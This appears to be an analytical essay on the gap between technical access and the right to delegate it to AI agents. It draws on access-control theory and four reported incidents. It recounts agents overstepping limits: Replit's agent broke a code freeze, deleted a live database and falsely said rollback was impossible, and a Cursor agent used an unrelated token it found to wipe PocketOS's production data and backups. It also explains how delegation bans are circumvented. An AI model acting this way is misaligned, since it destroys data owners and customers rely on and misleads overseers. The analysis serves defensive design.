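# Access versus authority when users grant AI agents power over shared systems

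## What it means to have access without authority

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by operating other software. It queries databases, edits files and sends messages, choosing each step as it goes. Access is the technical ability to do something to a system, while authority is the right to do it, given by whoever is entitled to give it. People mostly set agents to work on systems they can already access, and let the agents use that access. A shared system is a database, account, repository or service that other people depend on or have rights over. On such a system, a person can easily have access without authority, and an agent can then act on the access alone.

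Take an analyst at an online retailer. Her database login can delete the orders table, the record of everything customers have bought, because somebody once gave all the analysts broad rights so that they could clear away their own test tables. One evening she tells an agent to remove duplicate orders, leaves it running under her login and goes home. Whether it would be all right for the agent to delete the table breaks down into four questions:

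1. Can she delete the table?
2. May she delete it?
3. May she let something else delete it?
4. May that something work unattended, with nobody approving each step?

The retailer could answer yes to any of these and no to the next without contradicting itself.

### What the login settles

A login is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that it should carry out a request. A token is a string of characters that a system issues, often after somebody has logged in, and then accepts in place of the password. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that many tokens and fixed keys do not prove who is presenting them, so anyone who gets hold of one can use it.

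A credential's scope is the list of operations and resources it covers. Administrators usually define roles, such as "analyst" or "support", give each a set of rights, and assign people to them, rather than drawing up a list for each person. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, trace this practice to the 1990s and credit it with making access control workable in large companies. Roles are convenient but coarse, which is why the analyst was able to delete orders. Her orders table is also in a production system, the live one that customers and staff rely on, rather than a test copy.

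Some agents connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one application limited access to their account at another service without sharing a password. The person's approval is called an OAuth grant. The service then issues the application a token whose scope covers what the person approved.

None of these settings records what the retailer wants. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat permission to do something as the same thing as the power to do it. One of their examples is the command an administrator uses to give rights to users of MySQL, a widely used database. MySQL calls what the administrator gives a "privilege", but it is access. The command has an option that lets one account pass its rights to others, so even a database can separate using access from passing it on. But the option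 makes no difference when someone lets a program use her own login.

### Free to act, able to permit

Suppose the retailer has told its analysts to correct rows and never to remove whole tables. An analyst is then able to delete a table but isn't allowed to. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, call this an "illegitimate ability" and illustrate it with a story. An owner leaves goods with a broker and instructs him to sell them. The broker goes bankrupt, which in the story ends his mandate immediately, but he still has the goods and can sell them as easily as before. In their formal model, an ability is illegitimate whenever someone can take a step now but has no mandate that covers it. An employee who changes teams and keeps her old login is in the same position. A mandate can also outlast the ability to act on it, as when a broker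 who has sold all the goods is still authorized to sell them.

Now suppose the retailer does let her delete the table, perhaps because she built it. It doesn't follow that she may have an agent delete it for her. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, drew the distinction that explains why in 1913. Philosophers still widely accept his scheme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they disagree about its details.

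Hohfeld distinguished a privilege from a power. A person has a privilege to do something when she has no duty to refrain from it. She has a power when she can, by a deliberate act, change someone's legal position, meaning what that person may do, must do or owns. A landowner exercises a privilege when she walks across her own field. She exercises a power when she tells a neighbour that he may cross it too, because her words end his duty to keep off.

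The right to delegate is a power in this sense. By default, the retailer can object if anyone other than the analyst deletes its orders. If the analyst's permission is enough to remove that objection, she has changed what others may do on the retailer's system. Her own freedom to delete orders means only that she has no duty not to delete them, and being free of that duty does not enable her to release others from it.

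People handle the difference between access and authority well enough in daily life. If a house-sitter lends her key to a friend, the key will open the door, but the friend has no right to be in the house unless the owner has let the sitter admit guests. Similarly, if a signatory gives an assistant the company's bank card and PIN, the cash machine will accept them even for payments the company never agreed to.

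Some employers write the difference between access and authority into their rules. Under the University of Illinois Chicago's *Use of Your NetID*, a staff member who is allowed to look up student records must not let anyone else use her login to do so, even if she believes the other person has a legitimate reason. That person must get authorisation through the university's own channels. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute applies a similar rule to software. In *Protect Your Credentials from Agentic AI*, it tells users never to enter their institutional credentials into an AI tool without explicit approval from its IT division.

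An owner can care how someone uses a permission as well as who uses it, so a user who may do something herself may still lack the right to do it through an agent. This is true even though software has no duties for anyone to lift, which means an agent cannot trespass or be given a legal privilege. On one view, the agent is a tool, and using it is just one way of doing what the user may do anyway; *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) compares it to a browser that the user has chosen. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, frame the dispute as whether an account holder must exercise her existing permissions by hand or may use an automated proxy. They define the right to choose the proxy narrowly: the user must be able to withdraw it, the agent acts as her representative and not as a new account holder, it can do nothing she could not do herself, and the right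 concerns only the manner of acting. She might lack even this narrow right while being free to delete the table by hand. Where another company runs the agent, that company's legal position also changes, because it is now handling the retailer's data.

A person can also have a power without being allowed to use it. Sileno and his co-authors give the example of a man who has left the priesthood. Under canon law he keeps his sacramental powers but may not exercise them, so a sacrament he performs takes effect even though it breaks the rules. The law of agency has long dealt with similar cases, such as a manager whose signature binds her company even though the board has told her not to sign. In the same way, a company might have to accept what an analyst's AI agent did as binding and still have a legitimate complaint against her for starting the agent.

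An agent uses its user's account and permissions by default. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, updated in August 2026, accept this but do not allow unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or changes to systems. An analyst there could use an agent on her account, but she would break the rules by leaving it to work unsupervised overnight on a table of customer orders.

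The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* also treats whatever an agent does as the user's own action, and makes the user responsible for ensuring that it is appropriate and authorised. But accepting responsibility for an action does not make it permitted. A user who says "I take full responsibility" has accepted the blame but still needs the owner's consent.

### The people with a stake

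In the retailer's case, the analyst is the user, the person who sets the agent to work. The system owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide who may use a system and how. Here the owner is the retailer, acting through the manager it put in charge of the database. An administrator has the narrower job of granting and withdrawing access on the owner's behalf, but staff easily mistake the administrator's settings for the owner's decision. The administrator here gave every analyst broad access. Whether that also expanded their authority depends on how much the owner had left to the administrator's judgement.

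Other people may hold rights comparable to the user's. If the finance team has an equal say over the orders table, its members are co-holders, and the analyst cannot consent for them. The system also holds other people's data, in this case that of customers who gave the retailer their names and addresses to receive parcels. These customers have no login and will probably never hear of the agent.

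Users most easily forget the agent provider, the company that supplies the agent and often runs the model on its own servers. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* warns that an agent which can see the screen and share a user's login permissions may transmit student records, financial data or research files to outside companies. The University of Minnesota's security team reviews the use whenever a vendor gets access to university data, and again whenever the use changes significantly. The university's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that this is because an agent can link to new data sources on its own and suddenly widen the range of data it touches.

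Zhang and Xu add an economic reason not to leave the decision to the user and the provider alone. The provider does not necessarily bear all the consequences of its agent's actions. Some fall on the platform, on users who delegated nothing, or on the people at the other end of a transaction. When the analyst uses an agent to save an evening's work, much of the risk falls on the customers and the warehouse.

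### What changes when the delegate is an unattended agent

People lent each other passwords long before there were AI agents, and access control never handled this especially well. Wang, Li and Chen noted in 2008 that many access control systems were developed without delegation in mind, and that simply adding it could cause security breaches. But the borrower was a person, and Zhang and Xu note that for much of the internet's history the account holder also operated the account. Wei and Xiong find that today's authorisation model still "assumes a human at the end of every session".

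The plainest difference between a person and an agent is speed. Either can delete a table with one command, but an agent leaves less time beforehand for somebody to notice where its work is heading. The Kansas guidance says that a chatbot only gives a wrong answer, while an agent acts on its mistake, often before the user can intervene. If the analyst is asleep, the mistake may go unnoticed until morning. NIST's specialists include the deletion of entire datasets or codebases among the damage an agent with broad access may do, and a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025.

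An agent also uses its access more widely. The analyst asked for a result, and the agent picks the steps. It could flag the duplicates for her to review, delete them row by row, or build a clean copy of the table and drop the original. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process them locally or send them to a hosted analysis service. The user gets her report either way, but the second option gives the hosted service the records. Permission for one option does not necessarily cover the other, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. An agent can also exceed a limit on quantity by delegating. If it may buy one item and passes the job to two helpers, each allowed to buy one, the helpers can stay within their own limits and still buy two in total.

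This undermines the usual remedy, least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires, because someone has to know those requirements in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Both questions were still open for the US standards body in February 2026. Meanwhile, the agent can use all of the analyst's broad role, which was harmless while she used only a small part of it.

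The third change is the loss of a colleague who would stop to ask. If the analyst had asked a temp to tidy up duplicates, and the temp was about to drop a table called "orders", he would probably have phoned somebody first. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that organisations have always depended on this. An employee may be able and formally permitted to do something, yet hold back because the circumstances are odd, because a superior ought to decide, or because she wants to keep her job. Those restraints made it tolerable to give staff more access than they needed. A firm can reproduce some of them in software, for example by having the system require a second approval where an employee would have checked with a colleague. Others, such as professional pride or fear for one's reputation, have no straightforward equivalent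 in an agent.

Shajari argues this but does not measure how often people hold back, and many employees have dropped the wrong database table. Developers can also train an agent to stop and ask, though an agent working at two in the morning has nobody to ask. Still, the argument explains why old permissions are a poor guide to new uses. When the retailer gave its analysts their role, it relied on their judgment as well as on the role's limits. If it never mentioned agents, that is only weak evidence that it would have given the same access to a program working alone at night.

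Governments have begun to treat this as a security problem. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting agents. The guidance lists "accountability gaps" among the new risks. The retailer would have such a gap if its database log showed that the analyst had deleted the orders table, when she was in bed at the time.

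## What went wrong in four incidents, and whose permission was missing

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of two companies and, according to the *Financial Times*, brought down a service at Amazon. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had wiped a finished television series, which the broadcaster denies. The retailer's four questions apply to each case: can the user do it, may the user do it, may the user let an agent do it, and may the agent work unattended? Those questions are all about the user, but agents also disobey, so each case needs a fifth: did the agent follow its instructions? An agent can disobey a user who had the right to give the orders, or obey one who didn't.

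### Replit and SaaStr

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and letting an AI agent write it. The agent also sets up the database and puts the finished application online. On 12 July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, blogged about his first attempts with Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his later posts. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and he had spent $607.70 on one project in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

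On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his entire database. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent always to show him its proposed changes first. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. In another reply, quoted by Fortune, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

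Such replies are poor evidence of why the agent did it. A language model will produce an explanation of its behaviour whenever someone asks for one, and this agent's next statement was false. It said that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier saved version was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. SaaStr's account calls the false answer deception, but it also mentions that the agent could not read Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the mistake without intent to deceive.

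The agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin had posted that Replit offered no way to enforce one. He also said he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to do something, though the accounts differ on what. SaaStr connects the warnings with changes to the code during the freeze, while The Register reports them next to a complaint that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

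The agent could reach the live records because Replit gave each application a single database, which served both development and the finished product. SaaStr had assumed that there were two. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said that this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025), and within days announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically and restrict the agent to the development database by default. Replit also made restoring a project easier and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that any of them would enforce a code freeze. Unlike a freeze, the separation protects the live data even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

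Lemkin ran the business and the account. He had both the access and the authority to delete the database, and he had the authority to let an agent work on it. But he had forbidden any change at that moment without his approval. The case therefore mainly shows an agent disobeying its user on a platform that had given it production access, and the missing permission was Lemkin's own. It is a weak example of a user lending access that was not his to lend, although people often cite it in discussions of that problem.

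The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" overstated what was a quickly built pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback he believed impossible. The missing prompts are a real weakness, because almost everything known about the agent's instructions comes from Lemkin. But Masad confirmed that the deletion happened, and Lemkin's right to refuse permission did not depend on the size of his project.

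The answers would be different if a SaaStr events manager, rather than Lemkin, had started the same project with his login. She could have deleted the database just as easily, and might even have had permission to edit it by hand. But Lemkin would have had to decide whether she could open SaaStr's live records to another company's agent. If he had never agreed, his permission would have been missing from the start, even if the agent had then obeyed every freeze, lost no data and never made the news.

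The people in the records could have a complaint that Lemkin's ownership of the database does not resolve. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the end users of SaaStr's database among those harmed. Losing a directory entry for a day may do an executive very little harm. But an agent with unrestricted access to the database could also send the entry elsewhere or replace it with something false, and this one was already inventing data. Restoring the deleted records would not undo a disclosure. Owning the database did not entitle Lemkin to accept that risk for the executives. Whether they had accepted it themselves depends on how SaaStr got their details and what it told them.

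### Kiro at Amazon

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to one of their employer's live systems the previous December. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted about 13 hours. According to the newspaper, the agent had inherited the engineers' permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally required a second person's approval.

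Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and denying that AI was the cause. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false".

The two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. The *Financial Times* described which program made the change and how it got access, while Amazon described why the access existed. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also inherits any mistake in them, so Kiro could have made a bad choice using a role that should never have allowed it. Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. It called the interruption "brief", which understates 13 hours, and did not say how long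 it lasted. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, had a commercial reason to blame the role rather than the agent.

"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured role. If an administrator set up the role, the engineer who used it didn't misconfigure anything, though she may have been unwise to trust an agent with it. The phrase fits only if "user" means anyone at Amazon, rather than the software.

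Amazon offered its explanation to clear the AI, but it makes this incident the clearest of the four examples of access without authority. If AWS never meant the role to have such broad access, the engineer and her agent could both do something her employer had not authorised. In that case, she was in the same position as the retailer's analyst, and the missing permission was Amazon's, as system owner.

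In the *Financial Times* version, the engineer might have had every right to make the change if a colleague approved it, but that approval was missing. One of Amazon's remedies fits this version better than Amazon's own explanation, that a role was misconfigured. A misconfigured role can be fixed by correcting it, but Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which suggests that one engineer, or one engineer's agent, had previously been able to act alone.

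Neither side published Kiro's instructions, so it is unknown whether Kiro disobeyed anyone. It may have done roughly what the engineers asked, but by much more drastic means than they expected. That would make it different from Replit's agent, which disobeyed an order its user had repeated for days.

### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the job. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about 30 hours later in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

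PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found credentials that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's systems also accepted it for deleting storage. In nine seconds, a single command from the agent deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

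On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had any record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's post, written before the recovery, still circulates as a story of permanent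 loss. The lasting damage was a weekend without reliable records and a great deal of work, much of it by the rental firms.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's set-up steps made the widest token the easiest to create.

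This corrects Crane on environments and resources, but much of his complaint still holds. Those limits determine where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications, and he describes no ordinary token that would allow domain changes but forbid deletions. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the database. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, faulted Railway for issuing such powerful tokens and PocketOS for storing one in its code.

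Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, which is enough to show that it went beyond its instructions. Crane asked it to explain itself, and he presents its answer as a written confession. In it, the agent quotes a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of that rule more than its wording. The agent also quotes what appears to be a rule against guessing, and says it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is no better as evidence of motive than the Replit agent's talk of panic.

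PocketOS had the right to delete its own storage and to use an agent in staging, but it had not approved this deletion or given the agent this token. Letting an agent read a folder gives it access to every key inside, but a user who does so has hardly decided that the agent may use them all. As in Lemkin's case, the missing permission was the user's own.

The rental firms had more at stake than the executives in SaaStr's records. They ran their businesses on the database, and some had subscribed for five years. They had presumably left the choice of tools to PocketOS, as customers of software companies usually do, so it is hard to say that the company needed their consent to use a coding agent in staging. But they would probably have objected to an agent that could delete their bookings without anyone's approval. Crane wrote that the failure fell on people who had no idea it was possible.

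### The Challenge

*The Challenge Sverige* is a Swedish reality competition that Mastiff produces for the broadcaster TV4. Its second season was due to start on 22 November 2026. On 14 October, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished episodes and that the agent had deleted them all. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary of the report for the news site Omni, put the loss at many hundreds of days' work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI.

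TV4 then investigated, found that AI had played no part, and blamed human error. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* that a backup had failed but the raw footage had survived, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4 had to re-edit the season and moved the premiere to 2027.

The first version of the story spread further than the correction. Tom's Hardware put the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was more cautious and called the claims disputed on the day they appeared. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (2026) gives TV4's explanation in the subheading, but the article tells the story as if an agent were responsible.

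TV4's version is better supported. A named executive gave it on the record after an investigation, whereas *Aftonbladet*'s sources were anonymous and the reports based on them identify neither the agent nor its task. TV4 might have wanted to protect its production partner, and it has not identified the person responsible or explained what that person did. Even so, the case should not count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

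If the first report were right, Mastiff would have let the agent in, and the question would be whether Mastiff could decide that alone. A production company controls its editing server, but the broadcaster is waiting for the programme and has usually paid for much of it. Their contract might treat the finished episodes as Mastiff's until delivery, or it might give TV4 a say over how Mastiff handles them. In TV4's version, someone who could delete the episodes did so by mistake, so the incident doesn't raise the question of delegating to an agent.

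### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon's defence applies beyond Kiro. The company wrote that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". On this view, the incidents are ordinary access-control errors that happened to involve agents.

Much of the evidence supports this view. Railway carried out the PocketOS deletion exactly as it would have for a script or a person typing the command, and the danger existed before Cursor's agent encountered it. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee answers that the command deletes data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour period for undoing a deletion covers only deletions made through the website. Railway has since extended that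 period to deletions by command. If TV4 is right, a person and a failed backup can destroy a season of television without AI being involved. The repairs, which included separate databases, delayed deletion and a colleague's review, would have been good advice twenty years ago, as would giving out credentials that cover only the job in hand.

The claim that any caller could have done the same is too broad. If PocketOS had been running an ordinary script in staging, the script would have stopped with an error message when the credentials did not match. It would not have searched unrelated files for another key and tried that one on the storage. The overpowered token had been in the code without causing harm, and it became dangerous once something working there could find it and work out a use for it. Abdelwahab, whose company had a strong interest in making that claim, accepts part of this.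 He writes that the connection between what people ask an agent to do and what it does is looser than with a human user.

The same test gives a similar result for Replit. A conventional database tool deletes a database only when somebody runs or schedules the command, and Lemkin had done neither. It also would not have reported afterwards that his backups were gone. Amazon's argument is strongest for Kiro itself, since an engineer with that role could have typed the same commands, though she might not have chosen to delete a live environment and rebuild it.

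An AI agent is more like a careless contractor than a tool. A contractor might also search the files for a password, ignore a freeze and then give the client wrong information about the backups. After an accident, the company would ask who had let him in and whether that person had the right to, rather than treat him as a setting on an employee's account. That question still applies when there was an access-control error, because calling a role misconfigured means that it allowed something the owner had not authorised.

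These four incidents can show where permission was missing, which varied from case to case. They don't show that agents destroy data more often than people do. Four incidents that made the news cannot establish a rate, and journalists find a rogue AI more interesting than a careless employee, as the coverage of *The Challenge* demonstrated. The table gives separate rows to the rival accounts of Kiro and *The Challenge*.

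| Case | Could the user do it? | Did the user have the right to? | Could the user rightly have an agent do it? | Could the agent rightly act unattended? | Did the agent follow instructions? | Whose permission was missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, Lemkin ran the business | Yes, as far as the business was concerned | No, he had ordered it to show him changes first | No | Lemkin's; perhaps also that of the people in the records |
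| Kiro, December 2025 (*Financial Times*) | Yes | Normally only with a second person's approval | Apparently, since Kiro inherited the engineers' permissions | Not without that approval | Unknown | A second person's |
| Kiro, December 2025 (Amazon) | Yes, through a misconfigured role | No, if AWS never meant the role to reach so far | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Unknown | Amazon's, as system owner |
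| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, though its customers depended on the data | Yes, but it had asked only for work in staging | Not for this deletion | No | PocketOS's own; the rental firms had no say |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (*Aftonbladet*'s sources) | Yes | Depends on Mastiff's contract with TV4 | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Unknown | Possibly TV4's |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 (TV4) | Yes, a person did it by mistake | Unknown | No agent | No agent | No agent | None that concerns an agent |

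## How a user's access becomes the agent's

Kiro reportedly inherited the permissions of the engineers who ran it, and the PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file. Agents also gain access by working inside a session the user has already opened, or by using a token the user approved for them. Each of these four routes gives a system a different chance to check whether the user had the right to delegate, but none requires that check.

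### Four routes into a system

The simplest way for an agent to get a user's access is to work in the user's own session. The retailer's analyst logs in to the database, and the agent types commands in her place. The commands arrive over her account's connection, and nothing shows who wrote them. The database checked her identity at login, but she may have started the agent an hour later. A website has slightly more evidence, because inhumanly fast clicking suggests that a program is at work, but the speed doesn't show whether the retailer agreed to the agent's use.

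Ordinary computers give almost every program all of its user's access. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but could also search her email. The paper then compares two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the `cp` program receives the two file names as text and opens the files itself. Because the user could name any of her files, `cp` needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, which interprets what the user types, opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. The `cat` program needs no other access to copy the file, although in practice it also gets all of the user's access.

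An agent is in the same position as `cp`. The analyst gives it a sentence about duplicate orders, and it has to work out which tables she means, so it needs to look through more of the database than the job ends up using.

Miller and Shapiro call what Solitaire gets "authority", which they define as the effects a program may cause, directly or through other programs. Much of the research on access control uses the word in a similar way. This meaning is almost the opposite of authority as a right, so their arguments are about access. If Solitaire could steal the player's email, it would have the "authority" to do so, whatever she thought about it.

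A platform can also start the agent itself and give it the user's role. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle requests to departments such as HR and IT. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, whoever sets up an agent on ServiceNow must specify who may use it and whose permissions it runs with. By default, it runs as a "Dynamic user" and inherits the permissions of the person who invokes it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a separate account.

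The platform therefore checks whether the analyst is allowed to use this agent. But someone gave all the analysts that permission at once, perhaps without considering that each of them would be lending the agent the ability to delete orders. Because the platform starts the agent, it can tell the agent apart from the analyst, so it could also refuse deletions from any agent that runs in an analyst's role. A database could not apply that rule to an agent in a session the analyst had opened herself.

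On the token route, the analyst must approve the application on an OAuth consent screen. This would be a natural point to check her right to delegate, but the screen only records whether she agrees. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's scope limits what an application may do for a user but doesn't define what the user may do. The service that holds the data decides that by its own rules. A request to delete orders can therefore pass both checks, because she consented and her account has that permission, even though nobody has checked whether she had the right to give it to an agent.

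If she instead creates a token in her account settings and pastes it into the agent's configuration, the service may have no record of which application is using it. It does have a record that she created the token, and perhaps the label she gave it.

An agent that finds a credential in a file can get access without the user deciding to grant it. In the PocketOS case, Railway received a valid token and a command to delete a volume. Railway had no act of delegation to check, because somebody at PocketOS had simply created the token earlier, for managing web domains. If a colleague has left a key in a shared folder, the agent can even pick up access that the analyst never had.

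Researchers were arguing in the 1980s about a version of this problem in capability systems. In these systems, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and gives access to it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) recounts an attack that W. E. Boebert described in 1984. Bob can read secret files, so the system does not let him write to a low-security area of memory, where he might leak them. Alice can write there, and she stores her write capability in that area as if it were ordinary data. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to write there too.

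The attack works wherever a system cannot distinguish passing data from passing access. KeyKOS, a 1980s operating system, prevented it by handling the two separately. A token in a text file has no such protection, so permission to read the file also gives the ability to do whatever the token allows.

When an agent works in the user's session or with a key she pasted in, it is impersonating her, because it acts under her identity and the system cannot tell them apart. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), a draft from an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares this to a nightclub that gives each member a secret code. If a member tells a friend her code, she cannot shut the friend out again without changing her own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. The report counts something as delegation only if the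 user can withdraw it without changing her own access and the system can tell which actions were the recipient's. Token exchange, in which a service swaps the user's token for one issued for the agent, is one way to meet both conditions.

### How software represents the right to delegate

Computer scientists included the right to pass on access in their models more than fifty years ago. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) described access control as a table, which he called the access matrix. Each row is a domain, meaning a user, program or anything else with its own set of access. Each column is a protected object, such as a file. Each cell lists what that domain can do to that object, such as "read" or "write".

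Any entry in a cell may carry a copy flag, which Lampson marks with an asterisk. In his sample matrix, domain 1 owns a file and has given read access to domains 2 and 3. Domain 2's entry is "*read" and domain 3's is "read". Both can read the file, but only domain 2 can copy its read access into another row, with or without the flag. The separate "owner" entry is stronger, because it lets a domain give any row any kind of access to the file. Lampson thought it unresolved whether an owner should also be able to take access away, though most systems of the time allowed it.

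The copy flag addresses a question close to the retailer's third, whether the analyst may let something else delete the table. Lampson included the flag to stop faulty programs from handing out access for no good reason. Without it, he wrote, nothing could prevent "an undebugged subordinate domain from wantonly giving away access".

SQL, the standard language for working with relational databases, has the same device. It is the option that lets a MySQL account pass on its rights, and an administrator turns it on by adding `WITH GRANT OPTION` to a `GRANT` command. Suppose the retailer's database manager runs this command:

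`GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON orders TO analyst;`

`SELECT` lets the analyst read rows and `DELETE` lets her remove them, up to and including every row in the table. (Removing the table itself takes a further right.) The manager has left out the grant option. The analyst wants the agent to have an account of its own, so an administrator creates one called `cleanup_agent`, and she tries to give it what it needs:

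`GRANT DELETE ON orders TO cleanup_agent;`

The database looks for her grant option, does not find one, and gives the new account nothing. So she starts the agent in her own session instead, where it finds a duplicate and runs:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_id = 48213;`

The database checks whether `analyst` has `DELETE` on the table. She does, so it deletes the row. The rule that stopped her a minute earlier is still in force, but the database checks the grant option only when someone runs a `GRANT` command, and the agent doesn't need to run one.

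Lampson's matrix could represent the agent if it had its own row. He allowed programs to be domains, and wrote that the reasons for protecting users from each other were just as strong for programs. Miller, Yee and Shapiro explain why most later systems did not work that way. Systems that keep a list of permitted users for each resource need somebody to update the names, which is manageable for employees but not for programs that start and stop all day. These systems therefore run a person's programs under that person's account, and usually only an administrator can create a new account. The agent shares the analyst's row, so it can use the analyst's access without a copy flag.

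### Can a system stop people lending their access?

The retailer could try to close the gap by requiring every agent to use a separate account, giving those accounts no access to the orders table, and withholding the grant option from all its analysts. But an analyst who can delete orders could still write a short script that takes each command from the agent and runs it under her login.

Miller and Shapiro describe the general case, in which Alice can read a file and Bob cannot, but Alice can talk to Bob. She reads the file and sends him the text, and neither of them breaks a rule that the system enforces. In the PostgreSQL database, the analyst might not need a script. If she can create functions, she can write one that deletes orders and set it to run with its creator's access. Other accounts can then call it, even though she has no grant option.

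Bucci and colleagues conclude that limits on delegation make systems less secure and harder to use. People get around the limits by sharing a password or key, or by relaying requests when they cannot share it. Either way, the audit trail no longer shows who was responsible.

*Capability Myths Demolished* supports part of this argument and limits it. The paper disputes the belief that capability systems cannot stop access from spreading. In the systems it defends, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she has a capability to send him messages. If the designers don't trust Bob, they can ensure that nobody in Alice's part of the system can reach him. They can therefore enforce a ban on delegation, but only by keeping Alice and Bob disconnected.

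In the paper, relaying is a way to make access temporary. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol, who stands for some resource, for a limited time. She gives him a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps a switch that turns it off. Until she turns it off, the forwarder serves Bob as well as direct access would. A ban on copying capabilities would therefore achieve little by itself, because if Alice can still receive Bob's messages and act on them, she can pass them on to Carol herself.

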